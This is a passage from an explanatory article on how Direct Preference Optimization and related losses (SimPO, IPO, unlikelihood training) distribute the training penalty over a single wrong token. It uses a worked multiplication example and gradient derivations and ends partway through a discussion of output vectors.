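# Small errors in preference optimisation: how much penalty a single wrong token receives

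## What is preference optimisation, and what does it mean to penalise an error weakly?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one marked better and one marked worse, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers usually apply it after training the model first to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

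The comparison is between whole answers. Sometimes the worse answer is rude, rambling or off topic throughout. In mathematics and programming, it is often fine except for one error, such as a wrong product or variable name, that makes the whole answer wrong. Several groups of researchers argue that DPO penalises such an error too weakly. Whether they are right depends on how the loss works and on what "weakly" means, because people use the word in at least five senses.

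### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer before position $t$, and $z_v$ for the logit of a candidate token $v$. Then the probability that $v$ comes next is

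$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has if it buys 17 boxes of 24. The model has written "Each of the 17 boxes holds 24 pencils, so the school has 17 × 24 =" and a number comes next. Suppose also that a three-digit number is a single token and that only three candidates have logits high enough to matter: 4 for 408 (the right product), 2 for 418 and 1 for 398. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the logit of 408 also lowers the probability of 418.

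The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Even good answers have a low overall probability. If a model assigns each of 22 tokens a probability of 0.9, the full answer has a probability of about one in ten.

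Each term in the sum depends on the text before it. The word "pencils" after "= 408" is therefore a separate prediction from "pencils" after "= 418", and the two can have different probabilities.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response $y^+$, the better answer, and a rejected response $y^-$, the worse one. For the pencil problem, let the chosen response be "Each of the 17 boxes holds 24 pencils, so the school has 17 × 24 = 408 pencils in all." The rejected response is the same sentence with 418 in place of 408. Counting each word, number and sign as one token, both have 22 tokens, and they differ only in the eighteenth. (Some models split numbers into digits. The two answers then differ in the middle digit, which is still one token.)

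To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise contests. It gives each answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

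where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards counts. A lead of 2 means that the judge prefers the first answer about 88% of the time.

Before DPO, the standard procedure had two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model on the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high reward. The second stage also penalised the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. A coefficient $\beta$ set the strength of this penalty.

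Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The drift-penalised problem has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. DPO lets the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, stand for that solution. Write $G(y)$ for an answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model:

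$$G(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(G(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The awkward quantity here is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is $\beta$ times the margin,

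$$\Delta = G(y^+) - G(y^-),$$

which is the chosen response's gain in log-probability since the start of training minus the rejected response's gain. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta).$$

Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability then rises from −3.5 to −3.0, while the rejected response's falls from −5.5 to −7.0. The margin $\Delta$ is now 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the loss is about 0.60.

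DPO is a sequence-level loss, so each answer enters it only as one total over its tokens. The formula does not identify which of the 22 tokens made the rejected response worse. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. In such tasks the quality of an answer usually depends on many tokens, so their results provide little evidence about answers that fail at a single token.

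### Five meanings of a weak penalty

In the pencil pair, the first 17 tokens are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so they add the same amount to both totals and cancel in $\Delta$. The margin depends only on the number and the four tokens after it. One could therefore argue, against the worry that one total per answer is too coarse to target one wrong number, that a sequence-level loss is most precise when two answers are almost identical, because only their difference is left in it. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a way to measure the quality of preference pairs, uses a similar idea. It counts a pair as good when the answers differ a lot in the respects that matter and little overall. It measures the overall difference partly by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, which is one for the pencil pair.

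The worry and the reply support opposite conclusions, and neither is decisive until we specify which kind of weakness we mean.

The most common complaint is that **the wrong token has a small share of the update**. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that every token of a rejected response contributes to the negative signal, although only a few may be responsible for the error. Their example is a calculation with one wrong operand, where DPO also lowers the probability of the rest of the working. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, call the problem gradient dilution. They study how models extract structured records from text, where a right and a wrong record share nearly all their field names and punctuation and differ in a label or two. The cancellation argument looks strongest for pairs like these, so the two sides directly disagree here.

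By count, 418 makes up 1/22 of the rejected response, or under 5%. A longer answer would lower that share by adding other tokens, but it would not by itself reduce the coefficient on 418, because DPO adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length. Dutulescu and colleagues say that DPO gives all tokens the same contribution, while Lambert writes that each token receives a different gradient (the direction and strength of the change that training makes). Both statements can hold, because the same coefficient can multiply gradients of very different sizes, so equal coefficients need not produce equal updates.

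A second possibility is that **the gradient on the wrong token's own logit is small**. If a token has probability $p$, a small rise in its logit raises its log-probability at the rate $1-p$. Dutulescu and colleagues give the corresponding total over all the logits at that position as $2(1-p)$. When 418 has a probability of 0.11, the rate is 0.89, and the rejected response pushes its logit down strongly. When 418 has a probability of 0.99, the rate is only 0.01. The rejected response therefore corrects the model's most confident mistakes least. The chosen response may compensate, since raising the probability of 408 takes probability from 418, but it can do so directly only if it has a token at the same point after the same text. Two solutions that a model writes independently will often diverge long before they reach the product.

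**The pair may also stop contributing before the wrong token has changed much.** The DPO gradient of a pair carries a factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, the pair weight, which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 30, it is below 0.05. But the margin is a total over all the tokens, so any difference between the two answers can add to it. If the chosen solution is also tidier or differently laid out, thirty tokens could each shift a little and bring the margin to 30 while 418 stays about as likely as it was. This seems unlikely in the pencil pair. If the margin came entirely from the number, a margin of 2 would already raise the odds of 408 over 418 from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1, while the pair weight would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45.

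"Stop" is also a slight overstatement. In a simplified model without label noise, *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that the DPO margin grows without limit, but only logarithmically with training time. Late in training, each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount, about 23 when $\beta = 0.1$. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, asks when a pair's contribution becomes negligible in practice. He assumes this happens once $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls below a tolerance $\tau$, which represents the combined effect of noise, learning-rate decay and finite training time. The expression equals $\beta/2$ at the start of training, so if $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the pair's contribution is negligible from the outset.

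Kruzhilov found this dead zone when he trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent. At very small $\beta$, the model barely moved from its reference. He estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006, which puts the edge of the dead zone near $\beta = 0.0012$. The value depends on the set-up, and the optimisers that most developers use partly hide the effect. Since $\beta$ is typically near 0.1, the dead zone probably does not explain why an ordinary training run would leave a small error in place. It is more likely that other differences have already filled the margin.

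**The update can also move other tokens the wrong way**. In this case the push on 418 may be strong, and "weak" describes the net benefit. The loss depends only on the margin. In the example above, the chosen response rose by 0.5 and the rejected one fell by 1.5. If they had instead fallen by 0.5 and 2.5, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the correct answer would have become less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyses one training step on a pair that differs in a single token in the middle. Under its assumptions, the correct token gains probability and the shared words after it lose some. In the pencil pair, the update could therefore make the correct number more likely but "pencils in all" and the full stop less likely. The cancellation argument does not rule this out, because these words come after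 the two answers diverge.

Finally, **the label may never have recorded the error**. All the other meanings assume that the solution with 418 was marked as the worse one. But a label is a single verdict on two whole answers, and a small slip can easily fail to decide it. According to Lambert, the labels in most of the popular datasets for these methods now come from a strong language model that rates other models' answers, and such raters have known biases towards longer answers and text like their own. Those biases don't show whether raters also miss multiplication errors, but a rater that favours longer answers could well prefer a long solution with 418 to a short one with 408.

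Some datasets don't rely on a rater to judge individual answers. Lambert describes the data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is right more often, so the labels are good on average. But unless someone also checks the answers, the larger model's mistakes end up in the chosen responses, and DPO makes them more likely relative to what the smaller model wrote. Reweighting tokens in the rejected response can't fix this, because the mistake is in the chosen one.

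## How much of the update does each token receive?

If a checker catches the wrong product, the answer with 418 is correctly labelled as the rejected one. How strongly DPO then pushes 418 down depends on a coefficient that all the tokens of a pair share and on the size of the token's own gradient, which can differ a hundredfold between tokens.

### One coefficient for the whole pair

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(a)$ with respect to $a$ is $-\sigma(-a)$, so the chain rule gives

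$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The next step is to differentiate $\Delta$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out. What remains is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's, and each of these is a sum over tokens. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, that is, in the direction

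$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big].$$

The factor in front of the bracket, $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, does not depend on the token position $t$, so every token of the chosen response has coefficient $+c$ and every token of the rejected response has $-c$. When $\beta = 0.1$ and the margin is zero, $c$ is 0.05 for every token, including "boxes", the full stop and 418.

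(Anyone checking this against the original paper should use its main text. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues have the two answers swapped inside $\sigma$, which would make the pair weight grow with the margin instead of shrinking. Lambert derives the same gradient with the right sign.)

### Why equal coefficients give unequal updates

The coefficient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token in question. To find the size of this gradient, start with the logits. If the token is $k$, then $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

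$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } v = k,\\ -p_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The token's own logit has derivative $1-p_k$. The other derivatives are negative, and their absolute values also add up to $1-p_k$, because the probabilities sum to one. The L1 norm, which is the sum of all the absolute values, is therefore $2(1-p_k)$, the figure Dutulescu and colleagues use.

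For a rejected token, the signs flip. When 418 has a probability of 0.11, the update lowers its logit by 0.89 units and raises the other logits by 0.89 units in total, all multiplied by $c$. The other tokens share that increase in proportion to their current probabilities, so 408, already the most likely token, receives 0.84 of it.

Training changes the network's parameters, and the gradient on them is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, with the derivatives above as weights. Its length is therefore at most $2(1-p)$ times the length of the longest logit gradient. The update is almost certain to be small when $p$ is close to one. It can be large when $p$ is low, but its size then depends on the network, so the norm is best read as an upper bound on each token's influence.

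Some errors have no counterpart in the chosen response. Suppose the rejected response still contains "17 × 24 = 418", but the chosen response reads "Ten boxes hold 240 pencils and seven more hold 168, which makes 408." The chosen response doesn't contain the text "17 × 24 =", so only the rejected response acts directly on the logits at the position that follows it. If the model gives 418 a probability of 0.3, the norm is 1.4. At a probability of 0.99, the norm is 0.02, which is seventy times smaller.

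A toy model has only two candidate tokens, treats their logits as the parameters and holds $c$ fixed. In this model, lowering a wrong token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 47 times as long as lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5. Starting from 0.999 takes about 460 times as long. Real models don't learn one logit at a time, and another pair containing the same multiplication could lower the probability faster, but this pair will do little on its own.

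Adaptive optimisers don't fix the imbalance. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The division comes after the sum over all the tokens in the batch, so a token that added little to the sum still has little influence on the update.

### What this does to the dilution argument

The tokens in the rejected response don't have equal gradients, so 418 can receive a much larger share of the update than its share of the token count, which is under 5%. Suppose the model gives each of the other 21 tokens a probability of 0.9. Their gradient norms add up to 4.2, while 418, at a probability of 0.11, has a norm of 1.78, or about 30% of the total. If the other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, 418's share rises to about 80%.

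These shares are rough, since gradients for different tokens can point in different directions and partly cancel. They still weaken the simplest version of the gradient dilution argument. Once a model has learned the format of the records that Fodeh and colleagues study, it predicts the field names and punctuation almost perfectly, so these tokens contribute little to the update however many there are.

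Dilution does occur when the answer is long or when the model is confident in 418. In a 500-token answer whose other tokens have a probability of 0.9, the share of 418 falls to under 2%. If the model gives 418 a probability of 0.99 in the 22-token answer, its share is about 0.5%, far below the 4.5% it would receive if the update were split equally among the tokens.

The third condition is unusual wording. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.05 has a norm of 1.9, slightly more than 418 has. If another model wrote the rejected response, it may contain many such tokens, such as an odd heading or an unfamiliar way of introducing a sum. They are harmless, but they receive the largest gradients. A small error therefore shares the update mostly with other surprising text, and much less with the routine text around it. Dutulescu and colleagues met the same problem with chosen responses.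 To get a gradient that represented the whole response, they had to divide each token's contribution by $2(1-p)$, because otherwise a few surprising tokens would have determined the direction.

As a token's probability $p$ goes to zero, the norm rises towards 2, so at a fixed $c$ DPO gives the largest updates to tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes this effect for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell are bad. The loss on such a pair is small, but according to the paper's analysis, the pair weight often doesn't shrink enough to offset the large gradient on the rejected side.

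### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a longer calculation, the mistake often comes before the number that a checker marks wrong. Suppose the rejected response reads "17 × 24 = 340 + 78 = 418". The mistake is 78, since 17 × 4 is 68. The final 418 is the correct sum of 340 and 78.

A model that has just written "340 + 78 =" will probably continue with 418 almost every time. If it gives 418 a probability of 0.99 there, and had given 78 a probability of 0.3, the norms are 0.02 for 418 and 1.4 for 78. The two tokens have equal coefficients, but nearly all of the direct push on them goes to 78, which is the mistake. This is desirable because 418 is the correct sum of 340 and 78. A method that penalised the final answer heavily because it decides the grade would train the model against correct addition.

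The same thing happens with formatting. In one example from Dutulescu and colleagues, the prompt asks for a bare list in JSON, a data format, but the rejected response puts the list inside a code block. The mark that opens the block breaks the instruction, and the closing mark just follows from it.

This mechanism depends on the model having been unsure where it went wrong. If it also gives 78 a probability of 0.99, because it has learned that 17 × 4 is 78, the two norms add up to only 0.04. The rejected response then contributes almost nothing to correcting either number, and most of the update goes to the rest of the answer. This part of the loss works worst when the model makes a wrong step confidently and the working that follows is consistent with it.

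### A loss with the opposite behaviour

The weak push on confident errors comes from using $\log p$ as the quantity to reduce. Other choices behave differently. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed adding the term $-\log(1-p)$ for each token that the model should produce less often. Their aim was to stop language models from repeating themselves. The derivative of this term with respect to the token's own logit is

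$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big[-\log(1-p_k)\big] = \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{1-p_k} = p_k.$$

The derivatives for the other logits add up to the same magnitude, so the L1 norm is $2p$, with $p$ where the DPO result has $1-p$.

| Probability of the wrong token | Norm under DPO, $2(1-p)$ | Norm under unlikelihood, $2p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
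| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on confident errors and eases off once the token has become rare. (In the full objective of Welleck and colleagues the push on the unwanted logit is $(1+\alpha)p$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. Only $\alpha p$ of this comes from unlikelihood. The rest comes from the ordinary training term, which raises the correct next token and so lowers all others.)

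Using the unlikelihood term in DPO for the rejected response would require someone to identify the wrong token first. If the term were applied to every token of that response, it would push hardest on the tokens the model is most confident in, and in a mostly correct solution nearly all of those are right. DPO's small gradient on confident predictions protects the wrong "418", but it also protects the correct "24" a few tokens earlier.

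Applying the term once to the probability of the whole answer doesn't work either. If $P$ is that probability, the gradient of $-\log(1-P)$ is $P/(1-P)$ times the gradient of $\log P$. For 22 tokens at 0.9 each, the factor is about 0.11. For 500 such tokens, it is about $10^{-23}$, so the penalty almost vanishes.

Welleck and colleagues had a model continue a text, used a program to detect repeated phrases, and penalised the tokens in them. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 43% to 13%. Penalising a random 10% of tokens instead lowered the share only to 25%, and penalising a random 90% left it at 43%. Under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations, penalising a random 90% brought repetition down from about 50% to 23%, while penalising the repeated phrases brought it down to 2%. Picking the right tokens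 mattered a lot in this task, but the result doesn't carry over directly to small errors, because a wrong product is harder to find than a repeated phrase.

Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline called "Unlikelihood" in their DPO experiments, which they describe only as raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. This baseline does not show how $-\log(1-p)$ would perform on single wrong tokens either.

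### How the pair weight runs down

The shared coefficient $c$, treated as fixed so far, falls with the pair weight during training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 10, 0.12 at 20 and about 0.047 at 30. At a margin of 30, every token in the pair therefore has less than a tenth of its original coefficient.

Style alone can supply those 30 units. Suppose the two answers have 300 tokens between them that differ in style, and the log-probability of each moves by 0.1 in the right direction. This small change takes a chosen token from a probability of 0.80 to about 0.88, or a rejected one from 0.80 to about 0.72. Together these changes bring the margin to 30, whether or not 418 has become any less likely. If the model still gives 418 a probability of 0.99, the push on it is now the product of two small numbers, a gradient norm of 0.02 and $c$, which has dropped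 from 0.05 to 0.0047.

In many datasets, the model seems likely to learn style first. A preference for short paragraphs or a certain kind of opening appears in thousands of pairs, so the updates reinforce one another, while the product of 17 and 24 may appear only once. The pencil pair could even have a low weight the first time training reaches it. If the chosen responses throughout the dataset share a style, the model will have learned that style from earlier pairs, and the margin of a new pair will already be well above zero. In a run that goes through the data only once, as in the experiments of Dutulescu and colleagues, training never returns to the pair. This is an argument from the form of the gradient, though, and experiments would be needed to show how often it happens.

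Lowering $\beta$ delays the saturation but doesn't give the token a larger coefficient. At $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 30, the pair weight is still 0.43. Multiplied by the smaller $\beta$, this gives a coefficient of 0.0043, slightly less than the 0.0047 at $\beta = 0.1$. However, the coefficient is now about 85% of that of a pair at margin zero, compared with less than 10% at $\beta = 0.1$. This relative size is what matters with an optimiser that rescales gradients. Raising $\beta$ makes saturation occur sooner. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a margin of only 6 brings the weight down to 0.047.

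The model can still prefer the worse answer when a pair's weight is small, because the margin measures change since the start of training and the worse answer may have started out much more probable. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that DPO-trained models gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

Removing the pair weight would prevent the saturation, but Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of their method without it can cause the language model to degenerate. The formula suggests that this happens because $c$ stays at its full value without the weight, and the norm for a rejected token approaches 2 as its probability falls, so training keeps pushing that probability down however low it gets.

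### Dividing by length

The method that Meng and colleagues propose, SimPO, changes the score of an answer. It drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. It also requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount $\gamma$. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

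Each token's coefficient is now $\beta s/|y|$, where $s$ plays the same role as the pair weight. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and the two answers start with equal averages, then $s = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. A wrong number then has a coefficient of about 0.029 in a 50-token answer and about 0.0029 in a 500-token answer. Under DPO the coefficient would be 0.05 in both.

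SimPO divides each token's coefficient by the length of the answer, so a longer answer reduces the coefficient on a single wrong token, which doesn't happen in DPO. Because the division applies equally to every token, the wrong token's share of its own answer's total stays the same, but the balance between pairs changes. Meng and colleagues argue that under DPO long answers receive larger updates and dominate training. SimPO removes that advantage, which was useful for penalising an error deep in a long solution.

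If the chosen response in a pair has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 500, SimPO gives each chosen token ten times the coefficient of each rejected token. It therefore rewards the right number in the short response far more than it penalises the wrong number in the long one.

SimPO, however, is much less prone to the saturation described above, because it averages over tokens and so small shifts across many tokens don't add up. Suppose the 300 stylistic tokens make up two answers of 150 tokens each, and each token's log-probability again moves by 0.1. The difference between the averages changes by 0.2, or 0.4 after multiplying by $\beta = 2$. The weight falls from 0.73 to about 0.65, whereas under DPO it fell from 0.5 to 0.047.

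Length normalisation clearly helps in conversation. When Meng and colleagues removed it from SimPO, the win rates of two Mistral models on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers that corrects for length, dropped from 21.5% to 11.9% and from 32.1% to 19.1%. Chat answers rarely depend on one token, so this result doesn't settle whether the smaller coefficient in long answers matters for small errors.

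### Stopping at a fixed margin

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes the shape of the loss instead. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues designed it to avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry model. In a toy problem of choosing between fixed options, they showed that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't. Its loss for one pair is

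$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a setting with much the same role as $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the margin equals the target $1/(2\tau)$. The shared coefficient is $1/\tau - 2\Delta$, which falls in a straight line, reaches zero at the target and then turns negative. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. The table gives each coefficient as a fraction of its value at the start.

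| Margin $\Delta$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1.00 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −5.00 |

At these settings IPO stops far earlier than DPO. Fifty stylistic tokens that move by 0.1 each are enough to reach the target, and the wrong number then receives no penalty. If the margin exceeds the target, perhaps because the model has learned the style from other pairs, the update reverses and makes every token of the rejected response more likely, including 418.

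The fixed target can also stop the correction of a confident error before the model prefers the right number, even when the whole margin comes from the number and none from style. Suppose the model gives 418 a probability of 0.99 and 408 a probability of 0.001. A margin of 5 multiplies the odds in favour of 408 by about 150, but 418 began 990 times as likely, so it is still nearly seven times as likely when IPO reaches its target. At that margin, DPO still has three quarters of its initial coefficient and would continue the correction. A smaller $\tau$ raises IPO's target, and $\tau = 0.05$ gives a target of 10, which would be enough here. A fixed target replaces DPO's gradual decline with a definite end point, so it guards against saturation only if the developer sets the target high enough to correct the error.

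The table uses fractions because the raw coefficients aren't comparable. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's starting coefficient is 10, against 0.05 for DPO, but IPO is not two hundred times as strong, because its coefficient depends on how the loss is written. The survey writes the IPO loss as $(\beta\Delta - \tfrac12)^2$, which has its minimum at the same margin when $\beta = \tau$ but is smaller by a factor of $\beta^2$, or a hundredfold at $\beta = 0.1$. Adaptive optimisers also largely cancel such constant factors.

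SimPO's $\beta$ is on yet another scale because it multiplies an average. Dutulescu and colleagues set it to 10 in their comparison and set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens, dividing SimPO's 10 by the length also gives 0.1. A larger $\beta$ in one loss doesn't mean a heavier penalty than in another, though one can examine how the coefficient varies with length or margin within each loss.

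Meng and colleagues also trained four models on general preference data with each of the three losses and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which one wrong number makes the answer wrong. DPO, SimPO and IPO all scored below the starting model in every case, though sometimes by less than a point. SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO on two models and five and seven points lower on the others. IPO scored eight points higher than DPO on one model and sixteen points lower on another. The methods differ in several ways at once, and the training pairs weren't built around mathematical errors, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the coefficients. They also provide no evidence that dividing by length or fixing the margin reliably protects arithmetic.

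## What changes when the two answers are almost identical?

On its own, a rejected response heavily penalises an error that the model was unsure about and barely penalises one that it was confident in. In a minimal pair, where the answers differ in only one or a few tokens, the chosen response also acts at the position of the error, which changes this result.

### The shared opening cancels

The 17 tokens that open both answers of the pencil pair cancel exactly in the margin. They therefore contribute nothing to the gradient at any step of training, because the coefficients $+c$ and $-c$ multiply identical terms.

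The length of the shared opening therefore doesn't affect how much an error is diluted, so a slip in the last line of a long solution is diluted no more than the same slip in a short one. In a 500-token rejected response, the wrong token, 418, had a share of under 2%, but that figure counted all the other tokens. If 480 of them come before the error and also open the chosen response, they contribute nothing to the update, and 418 shares it only with the 19 tokens that follow.

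Dutulescu and colleagues complain that every token of a rejected response adds to the negative signal. In a minimal pair, only the tokens from the first difference onwards add to it.

Fodeh and colleagues point out the drawback that if the model gives a correct token in the opening a low probability, DPO does nothing to raise it, because the two pushes cancel there too. The probability can still drift, since the parameters that training adjusts for the number also affect the opening, but the loss doesn't control which way it moves.

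The cancellation requires equal coefficients in both answers, which some other losses don't provide. SimPO divides each answer's coefficients by its length. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 250 because it leaves out a sentence near the end. Each token of the shared opening then gets $\beta s/300$ from the chosen response and $-\beta s/250$ from the rejected one. The net coefficient is $-\beta s/1500$, so SimPO slightly lowers the probability of the opening. GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, shrinks only the coefficients of rejected tokens, to 0.489 of their normal value on average. With that average reduction, the net coefficient on the opening is about half of the chosen response's coefficient, and the opening becomes more likely.

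### Where the answers diverge, confidence stops mattering

At the first divergence, the two answers have different tokens after the same text, so both act on the same set of logits. The log-probability of each token is its logit minus the same normalising term, $\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Subtracting one from the other removes that term:

$$\log p_{408} - \log p_{418} = z_{408} - z_{418}.$$

The derivative is therefore $+1$ for the logit of 408, $-1$ for the logit of 418 and zero for every other logit, whatever the probabilities are.

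When the model is confident in the wrong token, almost all of the penalty on that token comes from the chosen response. Suppose the model gives the wrong token, 418, a probability of 0.99 and the correct token, 408, a probability of 0.001. The rejected response lowers the logit of 418 by only 0.01 units. The chosen response lowers it by another 0.99, because raising the probability of 408 means taking probability from the tokens that have it.

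The toy model from the previous section, with two candidate tokens and a fixed $c$, shows how much this helps. With only the rejected response, bringing the wrong token's probability from 0.99 down to 0.5 took about 47 times as long as bringing it down from 0.7. With both responses, it takes about 5 times as long. When the probability starts at 0.999, using both responses reduces the factor from about 460 to about 8.

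The probabilities themselves move unevenly. If the logits are the parameters, one step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log p_{408} \propto 1 - p_{408} + p_{418}, \qquad \Delta\log p_{418} \propto -(1 + p_{408} - p_{418}).$$

The gap always widens by 2 units, but for the confident error the right number supplies 1.99 of them and the wrong one 0.01. Early in training, 408 climbs quickly from almost nothing while 418 stays near 0.99. Only when 408 has gained a noticeable probability does 418 visibly fall. (In their theorem on pairs that differ in one token, Yuan and colleagues print the first expression as $1 + (p_{408} - p_{418})$. This looks like a sign error, since the method they use for the later tokens gives the version above.)

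Even for this confident error, the shrinking pair weight does little to hinder the correction. To make 408 as likely as 418, the number alone has to add about 6.9 to the margin, and at $\beta = 0.1$ that lowers the weight only to 0.33.

The result also applies to errors that carry forward. Suppose the rejected response is "17 × 24 = 340 + 78 = 418" and the chosen one is "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408". The answers diverge at 78 and 68, so the mistaken step gets the full push even if the model was almost certain of it. The final numbers again receive little, because each is easy to predict from the sum before it.

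### How much of the push reaches the rest of the network

A push of one unit on a logit may not change the network much. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden state $h$, and computes the logits from it. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_v$, and its logit is the dot product $u_v \cdot h$. The margin at the first divergence therefore depends on $(u_{408} - u_{418})\cdot h$, so training can raise the margin by changing the output vectors or the hidden state.

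The update can change the output vectors. The gradient for $u_{408}$ is $h$ and the gradient for $u_{418}$ is $-h$, so this part of the update has full strength. Yuan and colleagues analyse a model in which only these vectors are trained and the answers differ in one final token. If the model initially assigns equal probability to each token in some set of candidates, the right token becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. Their formulas also imply that the combined gradient has the same length regardless of the number of candidates.

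But this is a crude way to correct a multiplication, because it makes 408 more likely relative to 418 wherever the hidden state resembles $h$, possibly including after "19 × 22 =", where 418 is right.

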